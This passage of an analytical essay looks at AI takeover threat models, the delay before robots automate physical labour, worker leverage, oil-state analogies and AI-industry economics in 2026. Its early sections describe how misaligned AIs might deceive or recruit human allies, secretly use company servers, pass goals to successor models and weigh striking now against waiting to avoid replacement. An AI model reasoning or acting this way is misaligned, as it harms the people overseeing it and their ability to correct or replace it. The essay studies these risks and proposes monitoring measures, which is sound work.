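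Although the AI agents of 2026 could not replace a typical remote worker, the number of AIs Karnofsky had in mind no longer looks far-fetched. By the estimate mentioned earlier, the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents at once, which is close to that number.

The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and multiply. People could still switch off the servers, so the AIs would need some that were safe from shutdown. Karnofsky suggests the AIs could recruit human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later. The allies would own the server sites on paper, so the authorities might not realise what the sites were for. Alternatively, the AIs could secretly use a company's servers while appearing to do their jobs. Once the AIs had enough allies and weapons, governments might hesitate to attack them, as they do with some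 small countries today.

Karnofsky responds to people who doubt that software can be dangerous without a body by asking them to imagine a highly skilled population on another planet, about as large as ours and growing fast, trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and about AIs for the same reason.

The comparison is more convincing about gaining control than about keeping it. In Karnofsky's scenario, AIs eventually build factories, robots and military equipment, but during a long gap people would have to do most of that work. A handful of recruits could rent servers, but an arms factory needs thousands of workers and hundreds of suppliers, so it would be hard to hide. The AIs could avoid this problem by making a deal with a government that already had factories and soldiers, which Karnofsky mentions as a possibility. A takeover without robots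 would therefore probably depend on winning over existing institutions rather than building a secret base.

The takeover scenario also depends heavily on the assumption that the AIs cooperate. Readers asked why systems built by different companies would share goals, and whether people could benefit if they didn't. Karnofsky replied that there was no clear answer, but that AIs developed in very similar ways might well find it easier to cooperate with one another than with people.

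### The robot economy in *AI 2027*

Robots are much more important in AI 2027, a detailed fictional scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, the United States and China keep racing, and an American AI becomes far more intelligent than people by the end of 2027. It could perhaps attempt an open coup then, but people could probably still shut it down. So it gives excellent advice, trades favours with politicians and gradually becomes indispensable.

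In 2028 both countries set up special economic zones, where AI plans the factories and governments waive most regulations. People who have lost their jobs move there for very high pay, and the AI directs every detail of their construction work through phones and augmented reality glasses. By the end of the year the zones make a million robots a month. Without outside trade, the zones' economy would double in about a year, and trade makes it grow faster. Part of the scenario's argument for this speed is that a car factory produces roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year.

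By 2029, only a few niche human industries still produce anything useful to the robot economy. The AI keeps waiting because more robots make its success more certain, and people trust it more with each week that passes without incident. It kills nearly everyone in mid-2030, after the factories have run out of other land to expand into.

A million robots a month is much faster than the production figures discussed earlier. Starting from about 50,000 humanoids a year in 2026, output would have to double roughly every four months to reach that rate by the end of 2028. Denain and Rivière thought 5 to 10 million a year was plausible by the end of 2030 if people ran the expansion. The comparison isn't exact, because the scenario includes many kinds of robot and has a superintelligent AI design and build them.

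In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, people lose control before the robots arrive and are killed afterwards. The scenario describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of staying in charge, and the special economic zones don't exist until 2028. AI therefore gains control with hardly any robots, as Karnofsky says it could. If robots took 20 years longer to develop, people might live 20 years longer, but they would be working for the AI.

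Greenblatt describes a route between these two in *the 4 most likely ways for AI to take over*, a 2025 interview. An AI escapes from its developer, builds an independent industrial base and then kills most people. The base could rely on robots, loyal human followers or people the AI had enslaved. Greenblatt thinks that AIs with roughly human abilities could do this if they were fast and very well coordinated. But he is unsure how many robots would survive the fighting, and whether the AI's infrastructure would recover or collapse for lack of workers.

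### How many people an AI would need

An AI is self-sufficient when it needs no human help. Cotra thinks weaker milestones would be more useful for policy, such as ones based on how many people an AI population still needs and whether those people need expertise or only instructions.

In their debate, Cotra and Lee give very different estimates of how many people an AI takeover would need, but much of the difference comes from the scenarios they describe. Cotra suggests that it might take only thousands of people, working alongside millions of robots and doing the odd jobs the robots couldn't. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, wearing cameras and earpieces, to supply the physical labour for an entire AI-run society. For the AI of 2026, Cotra also guesses tens of millions.

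They do disagree about the later world, with its millions of robots. Lee still thinks that thousands of people would be far too few, because somebody has to climb telephone poles, crawl under floors to connect cables and fix whatever breaks at a remote mine. He adds that if an AI needed only a thousand workers, it could use unreliable robots and replace them every week.

To see how much automation each view requires, suppose that keeping AI running takes 20 million people today and that the amount of work stays the same. The 20 million is a made-up number in the range that Cotra and Lee suggest.

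| Share of the physical work that machines do | People still needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 million |
| 95% | 1 million |
| 99% | 200,000 |
| 99.99% | 2,000 |

Lee expects machines to do 95 to 99% of the work in many jobs, which would leave hundreds of thousands of people doing the rest. Machines would have to do 99.99% of the work to reduce that number to the thousands Cotra describes, so Cotra's figure applies only if the gap between cognitive and physical automation has almost closed.

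Cotra cares about these thresholds because they affect how a takeover might work. If an AI needs a million people, it has to keep a whole society functioning. If it needs only a thousand, it could rely on willing defectors or prisoners and would have much less reason to keep everyone else alive. AI's need for human workers could therefore stop protecting humanity from extinction well before AI became fully self-sufficient.

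The workers' expertise matters as well as their number. An AI that needs the technicians in Taiwan who know the quirks of particular chipmaking machines can't easily replace those who refuse to help. But if the work requires only following instructions, almost anyone can do it, and threatening or bribing a few thousand people becomes much easier. The experiment described earlier, in which AI advice didn't help novices complete a series of lab procedures, suggests that AI in 2025 still needed experts. Better guidance from AI could change that without any progress in robotics.

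The workers' location also matters. An AI could guard and feed 5,000 workers in one industrial town fairly easily. If the same 5,000 were spread across mines, ports and power lines in 40 countries, the AI would need to control 40 governments or get their cooperation.

### Machines that aren't robots

If AI developed the tiny, partly biological self-replicating machines that Cotra considers possible, it might become self-sufficient without good robots, and the number of humanoids would hardly matter.

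Small machines are attractive because they could be produced quickly. Forethought notes that smaller things are generally quicker to build, and that living things already reproduce much faster than factories. In good conditions, a fruit fly population can double in days and a rat population in about six weeks. Something that doubled every six weeks would grow about 400-fold in a year, compared with twofold for a robot workforce that doubled annually.

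These examples show that fast replication is physically possible, but not that anyone can design a replicator that does useful work. Such a replicator would have to build the machines that build other machines, up to chips and power plants, either on its own or by following instructions from an AI that knew how.

Lee agrees that enough intelligent AI would probably find a substitute for human workers, but thinks it could take decades. He gives the example of flight. Engineers have built planes that outperform birds in some respects, but they are nowhere close to building a bird, which can land on a branch and uses very little energy. Human hands, which can heal themselves, may be just as hard to copy.

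Cotra says she and Lee disagree about how quickly systems far more intelligent than the best humans could discover radically new technology. Such systems might need only a few well-chosen experiments if the quality of ideas is the main limit on research. But if the main limit is the time experiments take, even a million brilliant researchers would still have to wait for cells to grow. There is little direct evidence, because nobody has observed research by minds much better than the best human ones. Cotra thinks it is hard to be confident that this route is very unlikely.

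A long delay in robotics would not guarantee that an AI would depend on human workers for long. People who felt safe because robots still couldn't wire a house might be overlooking another technology that could end that dependence sooner.

### Whether the gap makes people safer

During a long gap, people could still physically stop AI by disconnecting it, refusing to repair it or declining to build more of it. They would also have more time to learn how to make AI trustworthy, and to notice if it wasn't.

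Some of the preparations an AI would make to survive without people, such as automating mines and chip factories, would be hard to hide but would look like ordinary business. A company would take the same steps to automate a mine whether it wanted to save money or was following an AI adviser that wanted the mine to run without people. In the summary of AI 2027, the AI easily gets robots built because people already wanted them. People who monitor factories can therefore learn what AI could do without human workers, but little about what it intends.

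Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough, because in civil wars and revolutions people can switch from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together. One reader replied that humanity should also be able to switch to fighting quickly against an AI takeover. Unlike in a civil war, almost everyone would lose, so people would have a strong reason to unite. The reader conceded that humanity's record of cooperating on global problems is far from perfect.

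Extra time can also help the AI. During a 15-year gap, governments and companies might come to rely on AI for most decisions, and a generation of managers might never learn to run a power grid without it. People could then still do the physical work but would no longer know what needed to be done. Meanwhile, every shortage of electricians or technicians would make automating their jobs more profitable, and any country that delayed this automation for safety would worry about rivals that didn't.

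A long gap probably lowers the near-term risk of extinction, because it removes the motive for the fastest and most complete disasters. Its effect on the risk of losing control is much less clear, and depends mostly on whether people use the extra time to check what AI systems are doing before handing over important decisions.

### Acting now or waiting

Greenblatt points out that an AI that wanted to take over during the gap would have a better chance if it waited, because it would have more resources and infrastructure. But while it waited, its developer might replace it with a newer model that had different goals, safety researchers might learn to detect it, or governments might start working together.

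An invented example shows how these considerations trade off. Suppose that an AI has a 30% chance of gaining control if it acts now. The attempt would disrupt human society so badly that the AI's infrastructure has only a 20% chance of surviving. Its overall chance of success is

0.3 × 0.2 = 6%

If the AI waits for good robots, the chance that its infrastructure survives rises to 90%, but there is a 50% risk that a newer model replaces it first. Its chance of success is then

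0.5 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 13.5%

So waiting is better for the AI unless the risk of replacement is above about 78%. At 80%, for example, waiting gives only 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 5.4%, and acting now is slightly better.

The length of the gap matters because the risk of replacement builds up over time. The next table uses the same invented numbers to show the longest the AI could wait for robots and still do better than by acting immediately.

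| Risk of replacement each year | Longest wait that beats acting now |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14 years |
| 20% | 6.7 years |
| 50% | 2.2 years |
| 80% | 0.9 years |

AI companies replaced their best models several times a year in 2026. If that continued, any single model would be replaced long before a ten-year gap closed. It could then have nothing to gain by waiting, and an early attempt might look relatively attractive even if it was unlikely to succeed. The danger to people would be greater than the AI's 6% chance of success suggests, because the AI would gain control in 30% of cases, and in most of those the infrastructure that people also depend on would collapse.

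Two changes to the example favour the AI. First, if each model could secretly pass on its goals to its successor, as happens in *AI 2027*, replacement would hardly matter and the AI could wait as long as it liked. Second, the takeover could be quiet, and dependence on human labour discourages a quiet takeover much less than a violent one. If people kept going to work while the AI took control, its infrastructure might have an 80% chance of surviving even without robots. Acting now would then have a 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% chance of success, which is higher than the chance from waiting.

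As a third option, the AI may be able to make a deal with people. *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) proposes paying misaligned AIs to reveal themselves and cooperate. An AI strong enough to take over would probably refuse, but one too weak to do so might have no better alternative. A long gap could extend the period in which such offers are worth accepting, if the AI had reason to believe people would honor them.

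### What people could monitor

Cotra argues that any AI that tried to take over in the near future would have to take steps towards self-sufficiency, and that people could look for them. She also warns against waiting for self-sufficient AI before putting safety measures in place, since a takeover could come earlier. Several things seem worth tracking:

- **The number of people AI still needs.** The count that Cotra wants would be most useful if it separated experts from people who only follow instructions, and recorded where they live.
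- **How long facilities run without anyone touching them.** A data centre that needs a technician every day is very different from one that needs a visit every six months.
- **Who can control the robots.** Karnofsky worries that AIs could help to design robots with hidden ways to take them over. A million robots that accept software updates from one company are a bigger risk than a million that somebody has to update by hand.
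- **Computing power that nobody can account for.** Greenblatt's concern is a "rogue deployment", in which an AI inside a company uses some of its computers without supervision.
- **Unclear ownership.** If AIs acquire servers or land through human allies, the legal owners may be unable to explain what the property is for.
- **Laboratory work that the staff don't understand.** Greenblatt expects AIs to direct experiments whose purpose people can't follow. This could be the only early sign of a route that doesn't need robots.

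Cotra expects a period in which nobody is sure whether AI has become self-sufficient. Robots would do most of the work, people would help here and there, and it would be unclear whether those people could be replaced. Asking an AI to prove that it could rebuild its own supply chain would settle the question, but Heninger calls a similar request obviously dangerous. A power company could run a safer test by operating one plant for a week with its staff outside the gate and counting how often they had to go in.

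## Whether the need for human labour restrains governments and owners

Several writers on AI think governments and companies treat ordinary people fairly well partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If that is right, full automation would remove an old check on power, while a long gap before physical work is automated would preserve some of it. For example, the technicians an AI would need to keep a power station running could also refuse to work for a human ruler. But this leverage would belong mainly to people whose physical work is hard to replace, and they might not use it to help anyone else.

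### The argument from dependence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people influence governments and markets in two ways. One is deliberate, as when they vote, strike or boycott a company. The other happens without anyone trying, because states and companies can't function without people. A government that wants engineers has to pay for schools. Even a dictator needs police, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may matter more than elections, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

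They argue that people will gradually become easier to ignore as companies automate to keep up with competitors and governments automate to save money, even without an AI rebellion or a human plot. They also don't think redistribution would solve the problem. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on a state that no longer needed them.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare AI to oil. A government funded by oil gains little by educating its people, and many such governments neglect them. AI could give every government a similar income that would never run out. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Binder similarly concludes that full automation "could make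 every state a petrostate", because citizens who neither pay taxes nor serve as soldiers would lose their leverage over rulers.

These arguments are mostly about a world where machines do all the work. Drago and Laine accept that people might still earn money from manual labour while AI lacks a physical body. Binder thinks factories might employ more people during an early boom in robot building, so workers' leverage could rise before it disappeared.

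During the gap, a government could also stop needing people's taxes while still needing their labour. In the high-elasticity example described earlier, physical workers such as electricians remained necessary, but the owners of AI received more than 99% of all income, so a government would get nearly all its revenue from AI companies. If the elasticity were low, physical workers' pay would rise and the government would still depend on their taxes.

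Workers also matter to owners as savers, because their savings help pay for new machines. In Edhan and Hellman's model, investors expect wages to shrink, so they may start to rely less on workers' savings while those savings are still useful. Owners who expected robots within a few years might similarly prepare to do without workers, so workers' leverage could start to weaken well before the gap closed.

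### Evidence from oil states

If rulers treat people better when they need them, oil wealth should make governments less democratic. Michael Ross (2015) reviews the research in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* and concludes that oil helps dictatorships survive. No country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. Until 1979, countries with and without oil were equally likely to become democracies, but after that, countries without oil were almost three times as likely. Ross thinks the change came when governments nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s and got control of the money.

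Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of 29 studies and also found a negative association between oil and democracy, although it varied between regions. Tsui (2011), in *More Oil, Less Democracy*, estimated that discovering 100 billion barrels of oil, about as much as Iraq started with, leaves a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below its trend three decades later. In Naked Capitalism's *More oil, less democracy* (2011), Tsui puts the effect at about 15 points for countries that weren't already democracies, roughly the difference between Bahrain and Saudi Arabia, and at essentially zero for democracies.

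Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, however, followed countries over time and found in 2011 that rising oil income didn't make them less democratic. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect either. Lall (2017), in *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate*, blames much of the disagreement on missing data. Dictatorships publish fewer statistics, and researchers usually drop cases with missing values, which leaves too many democracies in the sample. When Lall estimated the missing values instead, several studies that had conflicted all showed that oil had harmed democracy, but only since the nationalisations.

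Bad government is also unlikely to cause oil wealth. Ross points out that oil companies explore less in undemocratic and violent countries, which would tend to hide a harmful effect of oil. In *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development*, Cassidy (2019) used the location of rocks in which oil can form, which no government chooses, to estimate the effects of oil production. He found that it still held back democracy and the state's ability to collect taxes, although it made countries richer.

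The effect on dictatorships is therefore probably real, but the reason may not be that rulers stop needing people. Oil money also pays for more police and makes power more worth keeping. In an experiment with 1,863 Indonesian villagers, the political scientist Laura Paler found that those in a "taxation" group monitored their officials more than those in a "windfall" group. This supports the argument from dependence, but Ross describes the evidence from comparisons between countries as somewhat fragile.

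Rulers with similar oil wealth can also behave very differently. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income of just over $8,000 per person a year. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to fear of revolt, which leads some rulers to build welfare states. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would protect people from a government with advanced AI, because such a government could spot and crush a revolt early.

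Oil states are a closer analogy for the gap than for full automation, because they still need people to work the wells. In late 1978 strikes cut Iran's oil output from about 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million, and the Shah fled the following January. Qatar's government also needs physical workers, but foreigners make up more than nine tenths of the workforce. The government can deport those who cause trouble, so they cannot use that need against it as Iran's workers did.

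### What gives workers leverage

How much a strike threatens an employer or government depends on what each day of it costs (*c*), how many days it takes to restore the service without the strikers (*T*), and the chance that enough workers join in (*p*):

expected loss = *c* × *T* × *p*

Suppose a strike would cost $10 million a day, replacing the strikers would take 60 days, and there is a 50% chance that enough workers walk out. The expected loss is $300 million. If AI could take over the work within an hour, the expected loss would be about $200,000.

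Office workers would lose their leverage once AI could do their work, even if that work stayed as valuable as ever. A country that couldn't run its payrolls would still be in serious trouble within weeks, but a company whose accountants walked out could hand their work to AI the same afternoon. The company would then depend on the AI's supplier and on the technicians who keep the data centres running.

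The table gives a rough judgement of how several groups would compare during the gap.

| Group | Cost of a stoppage | Difficulty of replacing them | Ability to act together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricians | Construction stops, but existing wiring mostly keeps working | High, because training takes years | Good on large sites, poor across small firms |
| Dock workers | Large within days | Medium, and lower once crane drivers work from desks | Good, because a few ports handle most cargo |
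| Power-plant crews | Very large within hours | High, because plants differ | Good, but a government can threaten a small group individually |
| Police and soldiers | Decisive during a coup or uprising | Medium, if other units stay loyal | Poor, because refusing alone is dangerous |
| Office workers | Large if AI is unavailable | Very low once AI can do the work | Varied, but of little use |

Electricians could do especially well out of the data-centre boom. By the figures given earlier, a one-gigawatt site needs up to 2,000 construction workers, and leaving its hardware idle wastes about $500 million a month. That is about $250,000 a month for each worker, more than most of them earn in a year, so an owner would probably agree to a large pay rise very quickly. But high pay would not in itself give electricians political influence, and it would not help accountants who have been laid off.

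### Strikes in critical industries

The historian Timothy Mitchell argues in *Carbon Democracy* (2011) that coal helped to bring about mass democracy, because miners, railway workers and dockers could cut off a country's energy. Oil needed fewer workers and flowed through pipelines, which weakened that power. This is an interpretation of history, but individual strikes support parts of it.

Workers can use their leverage to bring down an elected government, as loyalists did in Northern Ireland in May 1974. They went on strike against a government in which Protestants and Catholics shared power. Power-station workers cut the electricity supply, and the British army didn't have the skills to run the plants. Paramilitaries also intimidated people into staying at home. The government collapsed after two weeks.

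Preparation can greatly reduce that leverage. British miners won large pay rises in 1972 and 1974, when power stations ran short of coal. Before the 1984 strike, the government built up large coal stocks, and power stations burned more oil during the strike. The electricity supply held for the year the strike lasted, and the miners lost. A government that expected trouble from power-plant crews could likewise train soldiers to do their jobs or install spare generators.

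Replacing skilled workers has had mixed results. In 1981 President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers. Supervisors, military controllers and non-striking controllers kept most flights going, but rebuilding the workforce took years. Hospitals have found replacement harder. The economists Jonathan Gruber and Samuel Kleiner studied nurses' strikes in New York State from 1984 to 2004 and found that in-hospital deaths rose by about 18% among patients admitted during a strike. Hospitals that hired replacements did no better than those that didn't.

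American dock workers have used their leverage to delay automation. In October 2024 about 45,000 of them closed ports on the East and Gulf coasts for three days and won a 62% pay rise over six years. Their new contract also keeps fully automated machinery out of those ports. JPMorgan had estimated that the strike could cost up to $4.5 billion a day, but such estimates are often too high because most of the cargo is delayed, not lost. In 2006 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a week-long closure of the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach would cost only $65 million to $150 million a day.

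A strike also works only if the government can't force people back to work. When Spanish air traffic controllers walked out in December 2010 and closed the country's airspace, the government put them under military command and threatened them with prison. They went back within about a day. The controllers were almost impossible to replace, but that didn't help them once soldiers were willing to enforce the order.

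### When soldiers refuse

Rulers have often had to offer something in return for military service. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that countries that raised mass armies for the First World War went on to tax the rich much more heavily than countries that didn't. Soldiers can also refuse to act in a crisis.

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to seize power and surrounded the Russian parliament. The commanders of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the building, and the coup collapsed on its third day. In 1961 French generals in Algiers rebelled against President de Gaulle, who appealed to the troops by radio. Many conscripts then refused to follow the generals, and the revolt failed within a week.

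Civilian workers can defeat a coup too. When right-wing troops took Berlin in March 1920, the army's leaders wouldn't fire on them. The elected ministers fled and called a general strike. Berlin lost its water, gas and electricity, and senior civil servants refused to cooperate. The new regime couldn't run the city and gave up after four days.

These cases are famous, and refusals that failed are easier to forget. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The government replaced him and sent in the army, which killed at least hundreds of people. Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers in a coup mostly try to join the side they expect to win. If so, a few refusals can set off many more, but a ruler who looks certain to win may face none.

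### Needing workers without giving them rights

Slave owners and colonial rulers badly needed workers and still treated them terribly. In 1860, planters in the American South depended on about four million enslaved people. A need for workers can even make oppression worse, because it makes forced labour more profitable.

In Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky's 2011 model, scarce labour raises the price of what workers produce, which makes coercion more attractive to employers. It also gives workers better opportunities elsewhere, which makes coercion harder. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether workers can leave. After the Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people, peasants in western Europe gradually gained freedom and better pay. In much of eastern Europe, landlords later tied peasants to the land.

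The need for labour gives rulers a reason to keep workers alive and able to work, but not necessarily to give them freedom. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies that relied on people still committed atrocities, but argue that such societies tended to collapse if they failed to meet basic human needs.

A more hopeful reply is that skilled work is hard to force. The economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea argued in 1984 that slave owners used pain to drive simple, exhausting work, but tended to use rewards when work needed care, as that of electricians and turbine mechanics does, because a resentful worker could easily do it badly. AI could weaken this protection, because a system that monitored every movement through a headset might be able to distinguish sabotage from an honest mistake, which overseers have always found difficult.

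### Replacements from the office

Drago and Laine expect some displaced office workers to move into manual trades, where they could replace strikers. Most would need training before they could do work such as rewiring a substation, but many could learn during a ten-year gap, and AI guidance could help them learn much faster. Governments could also recruit workers from abroad, as Qatar does. Ross cites research suggesting that oil-funded immigration may help governments to block democratic movements.

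The newcomers might not side with employers. Once trained, they could join the same unions as existing workers, and a larger workforce with shared interests would have more votes. But people who have been unemployed for a year have strong reasons to accept a job during a strike. Existing workers would also be tempted to protect their leverage by restricting entry to the trade, which would further weaken the position of the unemployed.

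### Drones before plumbers

Machines might replace soldiers and police well before they can replace plumbers. A surveillance system needs cameras and software but doesn't have to handle objects. An armed drone has to fly and aim, which is much easier to automate than repairing a boiler in an unfamiliar basement. A government could therefore automate much of its ability to watch and kill people early in the gap, while it still needed human workers to keep the electricity on.

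Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people seizing power have always needed others to cooperate, and that AI could remove that need. A head of state might commission military AI systems that were loyal to one person instead of to the law. A company's staff might build secret loyalties into systems that the army later bought. Or a small group might have sole access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy and weapons design. None of these routes requires a general-purpose robot. The plotters also wouldn't need to automate the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other troops didn't intervene.

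Armies that use drones still need people. By many estimates, drones were causing most of the casualties in Ukraine by 2025, yet Ukraine remained badly short of infantry to hold its front line. People also had to build, charge, repair and transport the drones. Those people could refuse to help, but a refusal in a repair workshop takes days or weeks to have an effect, while a coup may be over in hours.

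After a coup, the new rulers would still have to run the country, as the troops in Berlin discovered in 1920, and physical workers could strike again. But the rulers might have armed machines that would reliably enforce a back-to-work order, so the result may be closer to what happened to the Spanish controllers than to what happened in Berlin. The middle of the gap could be the most dangerous period, because rulers could then coerce people without soldiers' consent and would still have a reason to make them work.

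Cheap weapons can also spread power. Drago and Laine give the example of bronze, which was so scarce that only a small elite of chariot warriors could use it. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies, and inequality fell. Small drones look more like iron because rebels can afford them. But if the outcome of a fight depends on the best AI and the largest factories, whoever controls those will have the advantage.

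### Turning temporary leverage into lasting rights

Since the leverage may not last, workers would do well to exchange it for something lasting. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain many extensions of the vote this way. Rulers facing a revolt could promise to share their wealth, but people knew they might break the promise once the danger passed. Giving people the vote was more convincing because it was harder to take back.

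The length of the gap affects whether owners would agree to such a deal. Suppose that strikes would cost them $10 billion a year until robots arrived, while giving workers a permanent share of profits would cost $2 billion a year. At a 5% discount rate, the permanent share is worth 2 ÷ 0.05 = $40 billion today. Strikes that last *n* years cost

10 × (1 − 1.05⁻ⁿ) ÷ 0.05 billion dollars

This comes to about $27 billion for a three-year gap, so the owners would do better to wait out the strikes. It comes to about $77 billion for a ten-year gap, so they should accept the deal. The break-even point is a gap of about four and a half years. (The numbers are invented, and few workers could afford to strike for that long.) If the owners expect to cancel the deal once robots arrive, they have good reason to sign it however short the gap is, and the workers would gain little lasting benefit.

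One proposal is to strengthen democratic institutions before governments stop needing people. Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil, and its people have benefited enormously. Tsui's finding that oil hardly affects existing democracies also supports the proposal. But Lall found that since about 1980, income from oil and other non-tax sources has made democracies less stable, so a democracy can't assume it would be safe. Laws also need people to enforce them, and a right to protest would mean little if machines cleared the streets and no official could refuse the order.

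People could also own part of the AI economy. Norway's oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each citizen. A similar fund could buy shares in AI and robot companies while physical workers still had the leverage to demand it. But the government would control the fund. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut it roughly in half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Giving shares directly to individuals would make them harder to seize, though people short of money might sell them.

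Tax reform could preserve some of the link between governments and citizens. Todd Moss of the Center for Global Development has proposed that governments give oil revenue to citizens and then tax part of it back, so that people have a reason to watch how officials spend it. Governments could do the same with revenue from AI. Paler's experiment suggests that taxation can make people more watchful. But the government still wouldn't need its citizens, because a ruler who controlled the original revenue could stop handing it out.

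In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine warn that institutional reforms alone won't be stable, because the pressure to neglect people would continue while the reforms were under way. They put more hope in technology that keeps people useful, such as AI that individuals control and that helps workers instead of replacing them. But spreading powerful AI widely would also put it in the hands of criminals and terrorists, and they accept that fear of this could push governments to centralise control. Companies would also still prefer full automation wherever it was cheaper. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop people from gradually losing influence.

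Rules for military and police AI may be the most urgent, because those systems could arrive first. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI systems to refuse to help with coups, outside experts to check them for secret loyalties, and several people to share control of the most powerful ones. Soldiers and officials have the most influence over such rules while the armed forces still depend on their labour. A machine that reliably refused illegal orders could even be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript. But whoever controlled the machines' software updates might be able to stop every machine from refusing at once, whereas the plotters of 1991 had to persuade their commanders one at a time.

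## Which companies and countries gain power

During a long gap, owners of chips, power stations, machine tools and land would gain along with physical workers, because AI can't multiply these assets as easily as it multiplies programmers. AI companies' earnings would depend mainly on how many of them could do the same work. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip designer Nvidia made a very large profit while Anthropic made a small loss. The United States had most of the best chips and models, and China had far more factories.

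### Who keeps the savings

When the supply of something can't grow quickly, its owner can charge much more than it costs to provide. The difference is scarcity income. Suppose a bookkeeper charges $50 for a job that an AI could do with chip time costing $2. (These numbers are invented.) Who gets the other $48 depends on what is scarce:

- If many companies have a good enough model and chips are plentiful, competition pushes the price towards $2 and the client keeps nearly all the savings.
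- If only one company has a good enough model, it can charge just under $50 and keep almost everything.
- If many companies have the model but chips are short, they bid against one another for chip time. If that pushes the price of the chip time up to $40, the chips' owner makes $38 and the AI company makes very little.

Clients then spend what they have saved. If millions of people pay less for bookkeeping and use the money to rewire their homes or move somewhere nicer, electricians and landowners can charge more. Binder expects something similar once AI can run robots. Investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, which he thinks would raise the prices of physical goods at first.

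Some kinds of scarcity would last much longer than others.

| What is scarce | Who earns the income | What could end the scarcity |
|---|---|---|
| The best AI models | AI companies | Rival or free models that do the same work |
| AI chips | Chip designers, chip and memory makers, toolmakers | New factories, or weaker demand |
| Power and grid connections | Utilities, turbine makers, owners of connected sites | New plants and power lines |
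| Factories and machine tools | Manufacturers, many in China, Japan and Germany | More factories, which need skilled workers |
| Minerals | Mining companies and governments with deposits | New mines, or substitutes |
| Skilled trades | Electricians, mechanics and similar workers | Training, AI guidance or capable robots |
| Land in good locations | Landowners | Very little |

A company that owns both computing power and AI models can do well whichever one is scarce. Amazon and Google, for example, own part of Anthropic, rent computing power to it, and sell their own AI models.

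### Prices and profits in 2026

The 2026 accounts most resemble the case in which chips are scarce. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that Nvidia earned $65.3 billion on sales of $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October. That is 56 cents of profit per dollar of sales, a margin that would be very hard to sustain if customers could easily buy equally good chips elsewhere.

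Anthropic's revenue was also growing extremely fast, but the company spent most of it. *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, when the company made its first operating profit. In the third quarter revenue reached $17 billion, but the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the loss to $5 billion of computing power obtained at short notice. Without that expense, Anthropic would have made about $4.4 billion, but it would also have had less computing power to sell.

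An AI company can have pricing power and still lose money, because these companies spend heavily on training future models. Anthropic has also committed to spending $895.4 billion on compute, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. If its revenue keeps growing fast, this commitment could secure scarce compute before rivals get it. If competition drives prices down, Anthropic will still owe the money, and its suppliers will do better than its shareholders as long as it can pay.

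Customers may find it fairly easy to leave. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), Anthropic earns most of its revenue by charging for the amount of text its models process, and a smaller part from subscriptions. A customer who pays by use can send the next job to a cheaper model.

*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that this Chinese model launched in October at half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and scored 55 on a general index of ability, compared with 58 for Opus. But it cost the same as GPT-6.1 Sol, a closed OpenAI model. Competition therefore limited what AI companies could charge, but a model nearly as good as Opus was still far from free to use.

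### The value of a three-month lead

Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi model in November. Anyone with enough chips can download these weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run Kimi without paying Moonshot. Open-weight models limit what the leading companies can charge for work that the free models do just as well.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI uses a different index and finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Earlier releases lagged by 71 to 130 days, so there is no clear sign that the closed models' lead is disappearing. The lead may also be larger than it looks, because companies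 could have better unreleased models.

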